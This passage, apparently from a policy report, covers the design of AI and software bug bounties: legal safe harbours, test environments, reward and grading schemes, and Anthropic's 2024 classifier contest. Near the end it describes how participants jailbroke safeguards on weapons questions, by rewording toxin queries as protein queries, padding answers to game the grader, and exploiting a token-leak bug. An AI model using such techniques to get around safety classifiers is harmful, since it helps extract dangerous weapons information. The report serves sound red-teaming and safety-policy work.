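Even a participant who stays in scope may discover a flaw in another company's product. In that case, GitHub withholds the researcher's identity unless the researcher agrees in writing to share it. GitHub may pass on the substance of the report, but only after notifying the researcher and getting the other company's promise not to take legal action against the researcher. This protects the researcher well, but a company that refuses to make that promise may not learn the details of its own flaw.

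AI agents, models that can browse the web or run programs, make the boundary harder to draw. A participant might have permission to trick a company's agent into misbehaving, but if the agent then attacks someone else's website, that website's owner has not consented. An organiser can avoid this by giving the agent imitation websites. An AI company also cannot waive criminal laws about content. For example, permission to test an image generator does not make it lawful to create sexual images of children.

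### The gap that HackerOne's AI framework tries to fill

The Justice Department's definition refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", and it is unclear whether that includes a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. AI companies often treat such behaviour separately from security flaws. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its policy on publicly cataloguing security vulnerabilities, and asks people to report them through other channels. A prosecutor could cite this distinction to argue that someone who had jailbroken a model was not doing security research.

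HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, said the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). On 20 January 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for AI developers to adopt.

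A developer that adopts the safe harbour described by HackerOne (2026) recognises good-faith AI research as authorised and agrees not to take legal action over it. The developer also exempts researchers from some restrictive terms of service and supports them if a third party makes a claim over authorised research. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the developer owns or controls, so it does not prevent a third party from suing a researcher.

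The exemption from terms of service may be the most useful part, because researchers who probe a model risk losing their accounts long before anyone prosecutes them. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (the large models underlying AI products) offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

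HackerOne has had a safe harbour for conventional software since 2022, and its definition of good-faith research follows the Justice Department's almost word for word. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that the AI version extends to probing a model's behaviour, unintended outputs and ways around its safety measures. Owners of new programmes get the conventional version by default but have to opt in to the AI one. After that, they can switch it off only by asking HackerOne.

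HackerOne also sets conditions that favour researchers. The owner should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and if the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. The owner also cannot retroactively withdraw protection from research that met the standard. Without this rule, a company running a closed contest could reclassify a participant's earlier work as an attack because the participant had annoyed it.

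The framework's main weakness is that adopting it does not change a programme's scope. A developer can display the badge on its HackerOne profile and still exclude its newest model from the programme. The framework is also voluntary, and HackerOne's announcement names no developer that has adopted it. It does not bind prosecutors either, although they would find it hard to argue that access was unauthorised after the owner had called it authorised.

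The framework adds less for participants in a closed AI contest than for independent researchers, because contest participants already have an invitation and a scope. Johnson notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over who tests their models. OpenAI commissions work from a network of vetted testers, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year.

### The Zhujian Cup

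Participants in a closed contest usually have to trust the organiser's word that the target's owner has agreed to the test. If they have also sworn secrecy, they cannot easily ask anyone else. A Chinese student contest, the Zhujian Cup, shows how an organiser could exploit this.

Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence-related work, held the contest on 30 and 31 December 2023. Two hundred students from 29 universities took part. In *Capture the (red) flag*, Cary and Benincasa (2024) suggest that the organisers may have had the students attack a real intelligence target. They base this partly on three forms from the university's website that students had to complete.

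One form asked for ordinary personal details. Another was a political background check, with questions about punishments, close relatives and social relationships. The last was a signed pledge that students would attack "authorized attack targets" without damaging them or disrupting their service. Students also pledged to help delete the data they acquired and remove any back doors (hidden programs that let an intruder return). They promised not to disclose vulnerabilities or anything else about the contest, and accepted legal responsibility for leaks that harmed the organiser or the country.

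Such terms are unusual because hacking contests normally take place on a practice network, which contains no real data to delete. Cary and Benincasa also found no accounts of the contest by participants, although students had written about almost every other contest the two researchers examined. None of the sponsors was known for supplying practice networks. The university described the December event as the part held in a "public environment", which suggests that there was another part.

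Everything about the target's owner is inference, and Cary and Benincasa acknowledge that they have "no conclusive proof". They add that the New Year weekend was a good time to attack foreign organisations because their defenders might be on holiday. They also cite earlier cases that link Chinese university contests to espionage, including one at Southeast University whose infrastructure overlapped with that used to hack the American insurer Anthem.

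The pledge is fairly strong evidence that the students attacked a live system, but much weaker evidence that they lacked the owner's permission. A Chinese power company that had agreed to a test would also want its service to keep running, its data deleted and the back doors removed. The pledge mentions "critical information infrastructure", the term Chinese law uses for the country's own essential networks. A weekend is also a normal time for a student contest. The earlier cases make an unauthorized attack more plausible, but they do not show what happened in this contest.

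The students may not have known whether they had legal permission. The pledge called the targets authorised but did not state who had authorised them, and students who asked an outsider for advice might have broken its terms. The CFAA punishes only intentional access, so an American participant deceived by an organiser would have a defence, but she would still have to persuade a court, and foreign courts might apply a different rule.

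A participant can protect herself by asking for a signed statement from the system's owner that lists the systems and dates covered. She should confirm it using a phone number or address she found independently, since a dishonest organiser could supply a false contact. The NDA should also let her show the scope to a lawyer. An organiser with a secret target may be unwilling to name the owner, so a trusted third party would have to check the authorisation instead. Without any such check, a participant cannot tell whether the test is authorised or whether she is helping to commit a crime.

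### Four places to test

Once the owner has settled the legal terms, it must decide where to test. The four main options differ in realism, safety and cost. The costs below are rough judgements, because organisers have not published what each environment cost.

| Environment | Realism | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Live system through a monitored gateway** | Highest, since participants attack the real thing | Lowest, since they may see real data or cause a failure | Little to build, but staff have to watch the test and be ready to stop it |
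| **Replica** | Good if the copy is accurate and up to date | High, since accidents affect only the copy | The owner has to build and maintain a second system |
| **Emulated hardware in a cloud** | Good for software and the design of a chip, poor for physical effects | High, since staff can erase a damaged copy and start again | Expensive to develop, then cheap to offer to more people |
| **Supervised room** | High for a device that participants need to handle | Fairly high, since staff can intervene at once, though the device may break | Travel and staff time for a small group |

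A monitored gateway, such as Synack's, lets staff halt a test on a live system, but a command that crashes a server takes effect before anyone can react. For industrial control systems, which run machinery, the Defense Digital Service prefers a testing environment to the live one.

A replica avoids that danger, as in the Pentagon's 2017 contest, but it can produce false findings and hide real flaws. Engineers who set one up in a hurry may leave in a weak password that the real system does not have, which participants will then report. The engineers may also leave out a forgotten old server, the sort of machine an attacker would look for. The owner should therefore keep a list of the differences between the two systems and check each finding against the real one before repairing it.

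### Emulated processors: FETT, 2020

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the cloud to test processors that did not yet exist as finished chips. Its SSITH programme was developing processors that block common attacks in hardware, so that a software flaw would no longer let an intruder take over the machine. The agency's first bug bounty, Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), ran from July to October 2020.

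The research teams loaded their designs onto FPGAs, chips that an engineer can reconfigure to behave like another chip. They installed a full set of software on each system, including applications with deliberate weaknesses that an attacker could have exploited on an unprotected processor. Synack's researchers reached these systems through Amazon's cloud. A participant could succeed by breaking in through the weak applications or by writing a new application with a flaw that the processor should have made harmless but did not.

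More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours testing and found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three high-severity, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021). That is about 22 hours per person and 1,300 hours per vulnerability. DARPA also reports that they tested more than 980 processors. These were presumably emulated copies, since the programme had only a handful of teams.

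Most of the reports came from applications that participants had written themselves. If the organisers had supplied only their own weak applications, they would have missed most of the flaws and overrated the processors. Most of the critical vulnerabilities arose from interactions between the hardware, its built-in software and the operating system, so testing the processor design alone would probably have missed them.

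DARPA concluded that FETT had "proved the value" of the designs. The result is encouraging, since the supplied applications were exploitable on ordinary processors and participants mostly failed to exploit them on the new ones. But DARPA was judging its own programme, and it did not give the same researchers an unprotected processor to attack for comparison. Because the processors were emulated, the test also excluded physical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use to work out a secret key.

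The researchers confirmed four repairs during the contest according to the results announcement, or three according to the DARPA programme page. The research teams were to deal with the remaining flaws later. This was much less urgent than for a product on sale, because no customer was using the processors.

In June 2021, DARPA (2021) released the platform, which the company Galois had built, for anyone to use. Engineers can move a design between the cloud, where many people can attack copies of it at once, and a circuit board on a bench, where it can control real equipment. The release also included a simplified imitation of a car's electronics that DARPA had developed outside FETT, with steering, brakes and an entertainment system. A research group can therefore hold a similar contest without paying to rebuild the platform, though it must still pay for the cloud and the testers.

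### A device in a hotel suite: the F-15 test, 2019

Some equipment has to be tested by hand. In August 2019 the US Air Force let seven vetted hackers examine the Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station, an F-15 system that collects data from the jet's cameras and sensors in flight. They worked for two days in a Las Vegas hotel suite above the Def Con hacking conference. Marks reports in *Hackers just found serious vulnerabilities in a U.S. military fighter jet* that this was the first time outside researchers had been allowed physical access to the system.

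The hackers found vulnerabilities that could have shut the station down completely. Some were flaws that the same group had found in November, without physical access to the system, and that the Air Force had tried and failed to fix. These repeat findings are a good argument for inviting testers back after a repair. They are weaker evidence for giving testers physical access, because the group had already found those flaws without it, and Marks does not say how many of the others required it.

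Some reports exaggerated the test. The National Interest's *How to Kill an F-15 Eagle in Battle* says the hackers "gained access to an F-15 fighter", but they attacked one station in a hotel suite, not an aircraft. Losing the station would deprive the crew or commanders of data, but nothing in the accounts suggests that the hackers could have taken control of a jet.

It is also debatable whether this was a bug bounty. Defense Digital Service cites the F-15 as its example of an on-site bounty, but *Hackers Find Serious Vulnerabilities in an F-15 Fighter Jet System* (2019) describes a group under contract, which sounds more like a penetration test. Neither account specifies whether the hackers were paid per flaw.

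Defense Digital Service mentions that hardware owners can also send samples to researchers. The researchers can then work for weeks with their own equipment, but the owner cannot watch them or be sure of getting every sample back intact. This may suit a commercial router, but a supervised room is safer for a secret military device, even if only a few people can work there for a few days.

### The planned contest on building controls

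The Pentagon planned to use a supervised setting again for a contest on its building controls. On 13 January 2023 it posted a draft solicitation for "Hack the Pentagon 3.0". According to MeriTalk, the target network combined ordinary computers with equipment that controls machinery, and managed heating, utilities, fire safety and physical security for the Pentagon's facilities directorate.

The draft called for a private group of trusted researchers, possibly only "US persons", which normally means citizens and permanent residents. They would need skills in source code analysis and reverse engineering. SecurityWeek reported that the testing would take place in person and last no more than 72 hours. A short contest limits disruption to a working building, but it favours people who already know this kind of equipment, because others don't have time to learn it.

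There is no public evidence that the contest took place. News reports in January 2023 described the department as launching it, but a draft solicitation only shows bidders what the department may want to buy. No contract award, opening date or result has come to light. When CDAO announced its continuous bounty in December 2023, it reviewed the Hack the Pentagon programme but did not mention the building controls. The department may have dropped the idea or held the contest in secret. The draft is useful as a design for such a contest, but it is not evidence that the design works.

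### Giving outsiders access to an AI model

Testing a language model takes less equipment, because participants only have to send it text and read the answers. Anthropic gives people in its standing contest a free *model alias*, a name they put in their requests to reach the target. The alias leads to the same model and classifiers as the company's latest and most advanced product, which makes this similar to testing a live system through a gateway. Participants sign up with an email address that HackerOne supplies, and may use the alias only for authorised testing.

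An alias that copies the live product keeps the contest relevant, but the target changes whenever the product does. An organiser who needs a stable target can set up a separate platform with one fixed version. A separate platform also suits an unreleased model or safeguard, because the company can close it without affecting customers.

Participants' accounts on either system need an exemption from automatic bans. Otherwise, a company that suspends customers for repeatedly asking about biological weapons would suspend its most active testers. The exemption should apply only to the contest's target and end when the contest does, because a criminal who stole an exempt account could ask dangerous questions without losing access.

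Accounts exempt from bans can make an attack look easier than it would be for an ordinary customer. Suppose each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the company bans ordinary users after 20 attempts. An ordinary user then has about an 18 per cent chance of succeeding before the ban (1 − 0.99^20), while an exempt participant who makes 200 attempts has about an 87 per cent chance. A determined attacker can open new accounts, so the true risk lies between the two. The organiser should record how many attempts each success took.

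Logging every prompt and answer makes this possible. The logs also help the company reproduce a jailbreak from an incomplete report and investigate a suspected leak. Anthropic also uses its contest to test whether its monitoring systems detect vulnerabilities. For that test to be fair, the people doing the monitoring should not know which accounts belong to participants. The company has to restrict who can read the logs, because they may contain the most harmful answers anyone has extracted from the model.

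Participants do not need the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the developer's classifiers and retrain it not to refuse, and the developer could never take the copy back. If the weights stay on the developer's computers, the developer can end a participant's access at any time, but participants cannot study the model's inner workings or check for themselves which version they are testing.

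A model that can act through tools may reach outside systems even if its weights stay on the developer's computers. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached real outside systems, so an organiser has to test the environment's isolation before relying on it.

### When the tested version is not the released one

A company may change a model or its safeguards between a contest and a release. Anthropic's 2024 prototype, for example, refused many more requests than later versions. How far the contest's result still applies depends on the direction of the change. The simplest case is when the model stays the same and the company makes its classifiers uniformly stricter or looser.

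| | The tested version was stricter | The tested version was looser |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants found a jailbreak** | It should also work on the release | It may fail on the release |
| **Participants found none** | The release may still have one | The attempts that failed should fail on the release too |

A company that tests a strict prototype and releases a looser version cannot claim that the released version withstood the contest. Testing a version looser than the release is safer in this respect, although participants may spend their time on jailbreaks that the release would have blocked.

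Real changes seldom fit any cell of the table. New training may lead a model to refuse some requests it used to answer and answer others it used to refuse. The released product may also have features outside the model, such as web search or file uploads, that give attackers routes participants could not try.

The company can check for such differences by sending the logged prompts, including those that failed, to the release version. This is inexpensive and quickly shows whether an old attempt now succeeds. It cannot show what participants would have tried next, because they chose each prompt after seeing how the older version answered the last one. After a substantial change, the company has to invite people to attack the new version.

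## Rewards, grading and repair

When a participant gets past a system's defences, the organiser owes no reward until its staff have confirmed the finding. Grading and repair are routine for software flaws, but every step is harder for jailbreaks.

### A software flaw, from report to retest

Suppose a participant is testing a copy of an internal payroll system. She logs in as an ordinary employee, changes the number at the end of a web address and sees a colleague's salary. She reports the account, the address and the result, so triage staff can repeat her steps in a few minutes.

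Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied the records of Google's own programmes in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* and found that most reports never produce a bug for a product team to fix. Google's reviewers also merge bugs that share an underlying cause. In the payroll example, another participant might have used the same trick to read a home address. Both reports come from one missing permission check, so the organiser would normally pay only the first person to report it.

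Google rates the target and the attack separately, since a serious flaw in a minor product may matter less than a moderate one in a widely used product. A published table then gives the maximum award, which reviewers adjust for factors such as report quality and attack difficulty. OpenAI also pays more for good reports of software flaws. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix.

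A developer repairs the payroll system by adding the missing check. The participant repeats her original steps and tries similar pages, in case the developer forgot the check elsewhere. If she was working on a replica, the owner still has to make the same change to the real system.

### A jailbreak through the same steps

Suppose a participant reports a single prompt that she says gets a model to answer all ten of the organiser's questions about biological weapons. The staff try it and the model refuses. She may still be right, because a language model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that fails on one run can succeed on the next.

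The number of attempts allowed per question matters a great deal when every question has to succeed. If a prompt works 90 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, it has only a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten answers with one attempt per question (0.9^10). If the grader allows three attempts per question, the chance rises to 99 per cent. Allowing several attempts is more realistic, since an attacker can retry too, but an amateur may not know which of three answers to believe. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states in its public rules how many attempts count.

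Duplicate reports are also harder to identify in AI models than in ordinary software. Anthropic pays for "novel" jailbreaks, but there is no faulty line of code to show that two prompts exploit the same weakness. One practical test is to retrain the safeguard on the first prompt and see whether the second still works. This test favours the company, because a broader repair makes more of the other reports count as duplicates.

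The severity of a flaw depends on how much the model's answer would help an attacker. An answer about a weapon may be vague, wrong or no better than a textbook, so the organiser needs specialist graders. Anthropic's award depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

Most AI vendors whose policies address jailbreaks would reject a jailbreak report as out of scope before grading it. Piao and colleagues found that only 27 per cent of these vendors put jailbreaks in scope, compared with 90 per cent for model extraction (copying a model by querying it) among vendors whose policies addressed that.

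### Repairing a model

Retraining a classifier on a reported prompt and many variations of it is more useful than blocking the prompt's exact words, which an attacker could get around by changing a few of them. The retrained classifier may also stop related attacks that nobody has reported, but it may refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks.

Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution and calls this band of requests the "safety margin". It set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5's hacking safeguards than for those of earlier models, so the classifiers may sometimes block harmless requests for debugging help.

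Because dangerous requests are rare, a repair can block many harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. As an illustration, suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a new classifier cuts the number of dangerous requests that get through from 20 to 5. If the classifier also blocks an extra 0.5 per cent of harmless requests, the company turns away about 5,000 harmless requests a day to stop 15 more dangerous ones. A company might accept that ratio for biological weapons but not for minor hacking.

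The retest therefore has to cover both kinds of request. A few refusals of a harmful prompt prove little, because a prompt that still works 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 1 per cent, the company needs about 300 consecutive refusals. It should also try new wordings, and run a sample of ordinary requests from people such as doctors and biology students to see how many more the new classifier refuses.

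Companies set their own timetables for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, gets no guarantee that a developer will act on a finding. For flaws Anthropic reports to software makers from January 2027, it will allow 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others before it publishes them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Anthropic's contest rules, however, set no deadline for its own repairs. Repair deadlines suit jailbreaks less well because it is hard to tell when a jailbreak is fully fixed, but a company could still promise dates for its first reply and first retest.

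### What the companies pay

In August 2024, Anthropic announced a contest that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said in the announcement that it already ran an invitation-only programme that paid for safety flaws in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore exaggerated slightly when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs.

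Anthropic raised its maximum reward to $25,000 in May 2025 for the round announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Its March 2026 rules list a maximum of $35,000. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a full success, and OpenAI doubled that reward in July 2026.

| Date | Company and target | Top reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
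| **August 2024** | Anthropic, an unreleased safeguard | $15,000 | A novel universal jailbreak |
| **May 2025** | Anthropic, an updated safeguard | $25,000 | A verified universal jailbreak |
| **July 2025** | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | The first single prompt to answer all ten questions |
| **March 2026** | Anthropic, its latest safeguards | $35,000 | Each novel universal jailbreak |
| **July 2026** | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and, until 27 July, GPT-5.5 | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak |

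Neither company appears to have announced a higher maximum for jailbreaks since then. OpenAI later raised its rewards for software flaws, and it now pays up to $100,000 before bonuses for an exceptional one, twice the reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

The maximums are not comparable. Anthropic pays "up to" its figure on a sliding scale, so a valid jailbreak may earn much less. In 2025, OpenAI offered a fixed $25,000 for a single prompt that worked on all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several prompts. It could also pay for smaller successes at its discretion.

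There is some evidence that higher rewards bring better findings. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most important products from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared the six months after the increase with the 18 months before it. Findings that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose 211 per cent, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average payment for them rose 157 per cent. Findings of high or critical severity rose only 55 per cent, although the average payment for them more than tripled.

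The number of new researchers joining each month stayed about the same after rewards rose, but a small group of very productive newcomers arrived, and existing researchers turned to more valuable targets. The samples are small, and something else may have changed in the same months, although two Google programmes that kept their old rewards saw no significant change. This suggests that a closed contest benefits most from a bigger prize if the organiser is willing to admit the newcomers it attracts.

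### Paying the first winner or every finder

OpenAI's 2025 contest reserved the full reward for the first winner, while Anthropic pays for each novel jailbreak. OpenAI's 2026 announcement no longer mentions being first but does not specify whether a second winner would also receive $50,000.

A single prize can be worth little to each entrant. Suppose 100 equally able people compete for $25,000, and there is a 40 per cent chance that anyone wins. The expected payout is $10,000, or $100 per entrant. For 40 hours' work, that is $2.50 an hour. Doubling the prize would raise the rate to only $5 an hour if nothing else changed.

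Paying everyone who succeeds does not help much when the task is this hard, though the payment rule matters much more when success is likely. If 100 entrants work independently and have a 40 per cent chance of at least one success between them, each has about a 0.51 per cent chance of succeeding (1 − 0.6^(1/100)). If each success is a different jailbreak and earns $25,000, the expected payout per entry is about $127.

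| Chance that anyone succeeds | Who is paid | Value of an entry | Value per hour | Organiser's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | First winner | $100 | $2.50 | $10,000 |
| **40%** | Everyone who succeeds | $127 | $3.18 | $12,700 |
| **99%** | First winner | $248 | $6.19 | $24,750 |
| **99%** | Everyone who succeeds | $1,125 | $28.13 | $112,500 |

In the last row, the organiser pays far more but learns of four or five jailbreaks on average. If it pays only the first winner, the other contestants have little reason to continue once someone has won, and the organiser may learn of only one jailbreak. An organiser can cap total payouts, as the Pentagon did with its $110,000 pool for Hack U.S.

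Real entrants differ in ability. A specialist with a 10 per cent chance of winning the $25,000 would earn $2,500 on average, or $62.50 an hour for 40 hours of work, so low average pay mainly discourages people who know they are unlikely to win. Others may enter for the challenge or because they overestimate their chances.

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, analyse this decision mathematically. In their model, each person knows what searching would cost them and takes part only if they expect to win at least that much. If *V* is the prize, *P* the chance that someone finds the flaw and *m* the expected number of searchers, a person searches only when their cost is no more than

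*V* × *P* / *m*.

Inviting more people lowers each person's chance of winning, so some of them decide not to search. Usually the larger crowd makes up for this, but not always. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of finding the flaw falls from 31 per cent with two people invited to 29 per cent with four, before rising again. In another, where searching costs everyone something, the chance levels off at about 80 per cent as the organiser invites more people. The paper also shows that extra people do not reduce the chance of success when a flaw is hard enough to find, so an organiser looking for universal jailbreaks can probably invite more people without lowering the chance of finding one.

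In the model, a single prize gives the best chance that someone finds the flaw for a fixed prize fund, and splitting the fund equally attracts the fewest searchers. A single prize may still be poor value for the organiser, because smaller second and third prizes cost nothing unless several people succeed. The model includes only one flaw, so it leaves out the value of learning about a second, different jailbreak, which is the main reason to pay per finding.

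*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting a flaw with its own prize. Participants know this flaw exists, so they have more reason to search, and they may find real flaws along the way. In their model, one planted flaw is enough, and it helps most when the budget is small or the owner badly wants to find the real flaws.

In the example above, the organiser could set aside $5,000 of the $25,000 for a planted flaw that someone is certain to find. Each entry would then be worth $130 instead of $100. An AI company might plant one by weakening a classifier on one harmless topic in the test version. But participants may look only for the planted flaw, whereas the model assumes that anyone who searches looks for every flaw.

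### Unpublished rubrics and appeals

Anthropic grades jailbreaks against an internal rubric, at its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies grade reports on their own products by rules participants cannot see, and that one company may dismiss a jailbreak that another would put in its top category. Companies also have reasons to give low grades. Admitting that a jailbreak worked is embarrassing, and legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a written record of a danger could help someone sue the company for negligence.

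Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe disputes over severity but give no example of a company refusing to pay for a jailbreak that met its rules. An NDA could keep such a refusal out of public view. A company that graded unfairly would eventually lose good testers, but only if they could tell that the grading was unfair.

There are good reasons to keep some of the material secret. Published questions would give amateurs a list of what to learn. They would also let the company train its classifier to block those specific questions, which would make its safeguards look better than they were. A marking scheme for biology is even more sensitive, because it shows which details make an answer correct. An organiser might also withhold a few questions from participants, to check that a prompt works on more than the list they were given.

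A company can still publish its grading rules, such as the number of attempts allowed, the score needed to pass and the payment for each score. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes an openly available tool that scores jailbreak techniques by severity, flexibility and real-world impact. 0DIN runs a bounty programme for AI models, so a paying organiser can evidently make at least part of its method public.

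Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and ideally a way to appeal to an independent expert. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would publish how often they did so. The expert could sign an NDA too, so an appeal need not expose dangerous biological details. Appeals would take time and money, and people with worthless reports might file them, but an organiser could limit appeals to reports that had passed a basic check.

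### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A dispute in June 2026 showed why companies and governments need a common grading scale. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from the public entirely.

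On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a shared severity scale for jailbreaks, and it later published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Quartz reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies helping to write it. Graders score a jailbreak on four points:

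- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be.

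The rating therefore depends on when the jailbreak appears. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today it would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

A grader may raise the calculated level but never lower it. For example, a narrow trick that reveals one devastating flaw in widely used software could get a higher level for that output alone, although it would not count as a universal jailbreak. This makes it harder for a company to play down a jailbreak at the end of the process, but it can still give low marks on the four points at the start.

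In a closed contest, a technique can score zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so an NDA could lower a jailbreak's severity rating without making the model safer. A grader should also ask how easily someone outside the contest could find it, and revise the score if the technique leaks.

The scale covers only hacking and would need changes to be used for biology. Jailbreaks score highest for capability gain when they produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, whereas contests on biological weapons focus mainly on help for amateurs. The scale also doesn't set payments.

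### AI-generated reports and GitHub's two tiers

Grading now takes longer because AI makes plausible reports easy to write. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, ended its cash bounty in January 2026 after fewer than 5 per cent of reports proved to be real vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News (2026). If each report took an hour to check, staff would spend more than 20 hours for every real vulnerability at that rate.

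GitHub told researchers in *Raising the bar* to prepare a working demonstration before submitting a report. Later, in *Next chapter* (2026), it moved its best rewards into VIP, a permanent invitation-only tier. The new rates apply to reports submitted from 27 July 2026.

| Severity | Old public reward | New public reward | VIP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| **Medium** | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
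| **High** | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| **Critical** | $20,000–$30,000 or more | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's VIP rates, which it presents as higher rewards for its best researchers, are three to four times the new public rates. They all fall within the ranges that anyone could earn before, so the change mostly reduced public rewards. The public programme now pays less than it did nine years ago, when GitHub set a minimum of $555 and a maximum of $20,000 (*Doubling Bug Bounty rewards*, 2017).

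A researcher qualifies for the VIP tier with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low findings. GitHub says the new system rewards better reports rather than more of them, but accepting seven low findings is an odd fit with that aim. The difference in rewards between the tiers may also encourage researchers to delay reports. Someone who finds a critical flaw before joining could report it at once for $10,000, or first submit seven low findings, hope for an invitation and then report the critical flaw for $30,000. A researcher who waits risks someone else reporting the flaw first, but GitHub's customers remain exposed during the delay.

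The Hacker News points out that the invitation-only tier may also narrow the range of people who examine GitHub. The tier can include non-public targets, since GitHub (2023) had earlier invited VIP researchers to test features before release. Newcomers therefore miss out on some targets as well as the higher rates.

Curl's later experience suggests that the problem may be changing. By April 2026, after curl had ended its cash rewards, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15 to 16 per cent of them were real vulnerabilities. The maintainer said that nearly all the reports appeared to involve AI and that most were now of high quality. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who submitted junk for money, or the AI tools may have improved. The staff had to check more reports, and an organiser that closes its programme in response could now turn away useful findings.

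## Closed contests and tests on AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each run several closed contests on AI models. Anthropic described its 2024 contest in detail, including what went badly. OpenAI has run contests on four models but has not added results to any of its announcements.

### Anthropic's prototype safeguard, 2024

Anthropic's 2024 contest targeted prototype classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model already on sale. In its August announcement, Anthropic said it would contact applicants in the autumn and listed hacking among the subjects. But the contest, which lasted two months, covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

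Sharma and colleagues gave participants ten questions and a description of the safeguard's design. After submitting a report, a participant learned which answers had passed and, for most of the contest, could try once more. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of an average answer from a model without safeguards. A language model graded each answer by checking it against a list of details that a model without safeguards usually gives.

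About 183 of the 405 people Anthropic invited became active. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the contest (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each. Anthropic's figure of more than 3,000 hours reflects the lower end of that range. The researchers counted the blocks of time in which each user was active, then adjusted the total using participants' own reports of their hours. They warn that this adjustment may make the estimate too high. They paid $50 for each survey response and spent almost $3,000, so they had fewer than 60 responses.

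Participants submitted 113 jailbreak reports. None got passing answers to all ten questions, and nine got more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report got more than five passing answers, and the most successful participant got six across all their reports.

More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest. Since a universal jailbreak had to answer all ten, one or two hard questions could decide the outcome of the contest.

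The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grader. Some participants reworded a question about a toxin as an innocent question about a protein and got an answer that happened to include details on the grader's list. Others drew out very long answers, which picked up points through sheer volume. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers would have helped an attacker much less than their scores suggest. They are probably right, but participants also spent time on the grader that a real attacker would have spent on the classifiers.

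One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. A programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier flagged an answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report, because the classifier had worked and the error was in the surrounding software. An attacker could use either kind of failure, so the finding that nobody discovered a universal jailbreak applies to the classifiers, not to the whole system that participants attacked.

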